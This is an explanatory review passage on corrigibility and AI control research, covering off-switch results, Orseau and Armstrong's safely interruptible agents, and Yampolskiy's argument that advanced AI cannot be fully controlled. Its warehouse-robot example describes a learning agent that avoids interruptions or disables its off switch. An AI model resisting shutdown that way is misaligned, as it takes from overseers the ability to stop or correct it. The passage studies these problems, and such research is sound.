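Some recent papers claim considerable progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result holds only for a machine already trying to do what is best for people, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes it. An extension covers new machines that the first machine creates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of built-in values, including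 truthfulness and avoiding irreversible actions, is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

Nayebi (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because corrigibility requires much less than a complete account of human values. The proofs assume that the machine has the specified goals. They don't show whether training can reliably produce those goals in a neural network.

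### Interrupting a robot while it learns

A robot that learns by trial and error could come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner values the outdoor work more. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch instead.

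Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy and keep its effects out of what the robot learns. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning scores each action as if the robot will make its best available move next, even if a person forces a different one. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the move that actually followed, so each shutdown lowers the score for going outside. Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to use the move the robot would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong prove that robots using Q-learning or the modified Sarsa eventually behave as if nobody will ever interrupt them again.

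The proof assumes that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, which isn't true of a robot that can fall downstairs and break. It also assumes that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so it shows that interruptions won't spoil a good goal but doesn't help if the reward was wrong to begin with.

A third assumption is the most awkward for anyone who wants to be able to stop a robot at any moment. The robot has to keep exploring, so a press of the button can't always take effect while it is learning. The chance that a press works rises towards 100% over time, but under one schedule that the proof allows, the robot would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Designers could reduce that share, but the robot would then explore less in the situations where people interrupt it.

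In the off-switch game, the robot treats a press of the button as evidence that its action was bad, whereas under safe interruptibility the warehouse robot learns nothing from the press. Learning nothing makes sense when someone stops the robot because of rain, but it would be a mistake if the robot had been gripping a patient too hard. Robots that train on human corrections, as HG-DAgger's do, need the information that safe interruptibility discards. A robot subject to both kinds of interruption would need a way to tell them apart, and the simplest might be to have a separate button for each.

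### Whether full control is impossible

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI while keeping it safe. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a driverless car might respond to "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good.

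His argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders a machine to "Disobey!", obeying the order means disobeying it, and disobeying it means obeying. The machine can't comply either way, so it is not under complete control.

The paradoxical order "Disobey!" shows that no machine can follow every order that a person can put into words. The limit comes from the order itself, so it applies equally to a soldier or a very simple computer. It doesn't show that people would be unable to stop the machine. A designer can avoid the paradox by limiting human control to a red button, or to a fixed list of commands that don't refer to obedience, such as "stop", "slow down" and "go to room 12".

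Contradictory orders from different people, such as the hospital robot's patient and operator, are a more practical problem. Ranking people's authority determines which order the robot follows, but the person who is overruled doesn't have unconditional control. So the argument counts against giving unconditional control to everyone at once, but not against giving it to one person.

The rest of the argument depends more on assertion. Yampolskiy says that a superintelligent adviser would have different values from ours, and that any difference means we are neither safe nor in control. He doesn't prove either claim, and people are often safe with doctors whose values differ from theirs. He then says that implicit and aligned control are trade-offs between the two extremes, and that they guarantee neither safety nor control. He gives no separate proof of this either, and a car that pulls over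 at the first safe place seems to give its passenger a fair amount of both.

Yampolskiy also draws on proven limits in other fields. In control theory, a regulator that responds only to errors can't eliminate them, since it would then have nothing to respond to. A thermostat has this limitation and still keeps a room comfortable. The law of requisite variety says roughly that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. This is a better argument against human supervision, because a person with a stop button has only one response. But one response can be enough if the machine is safe in every situation once stopped, which is nearly true of a slow wheeled robot but not of a walking one.

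His conclusion is also about a much more powerful machine than any robot in use. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to future work. He reasons that a solution to the hardest case would also solve the simpler ones. That is fair, but showing that the hardest case can't be solved doesn't show that the simpler ones can't. Even if nobody could control a superintelligence, a hospital might still control its delivery robot. He says himself that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully controllable and safe.

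Some researchers quoted in the paper are more optimistic. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argues that early failures are weak evidence about whether a problem is solvable unless they lead to a proof that it is impossible. Baumann put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80% after allowing for other people's doubts. These are also opinions, and Yampolskiy is right that they don't prove that control is possible.

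He does allow that people could trade some of a machine's capability for some control, and that this could be very beneficial with only limited risk. Uber did something like this when it slowed its test cars after the Tempe crash.
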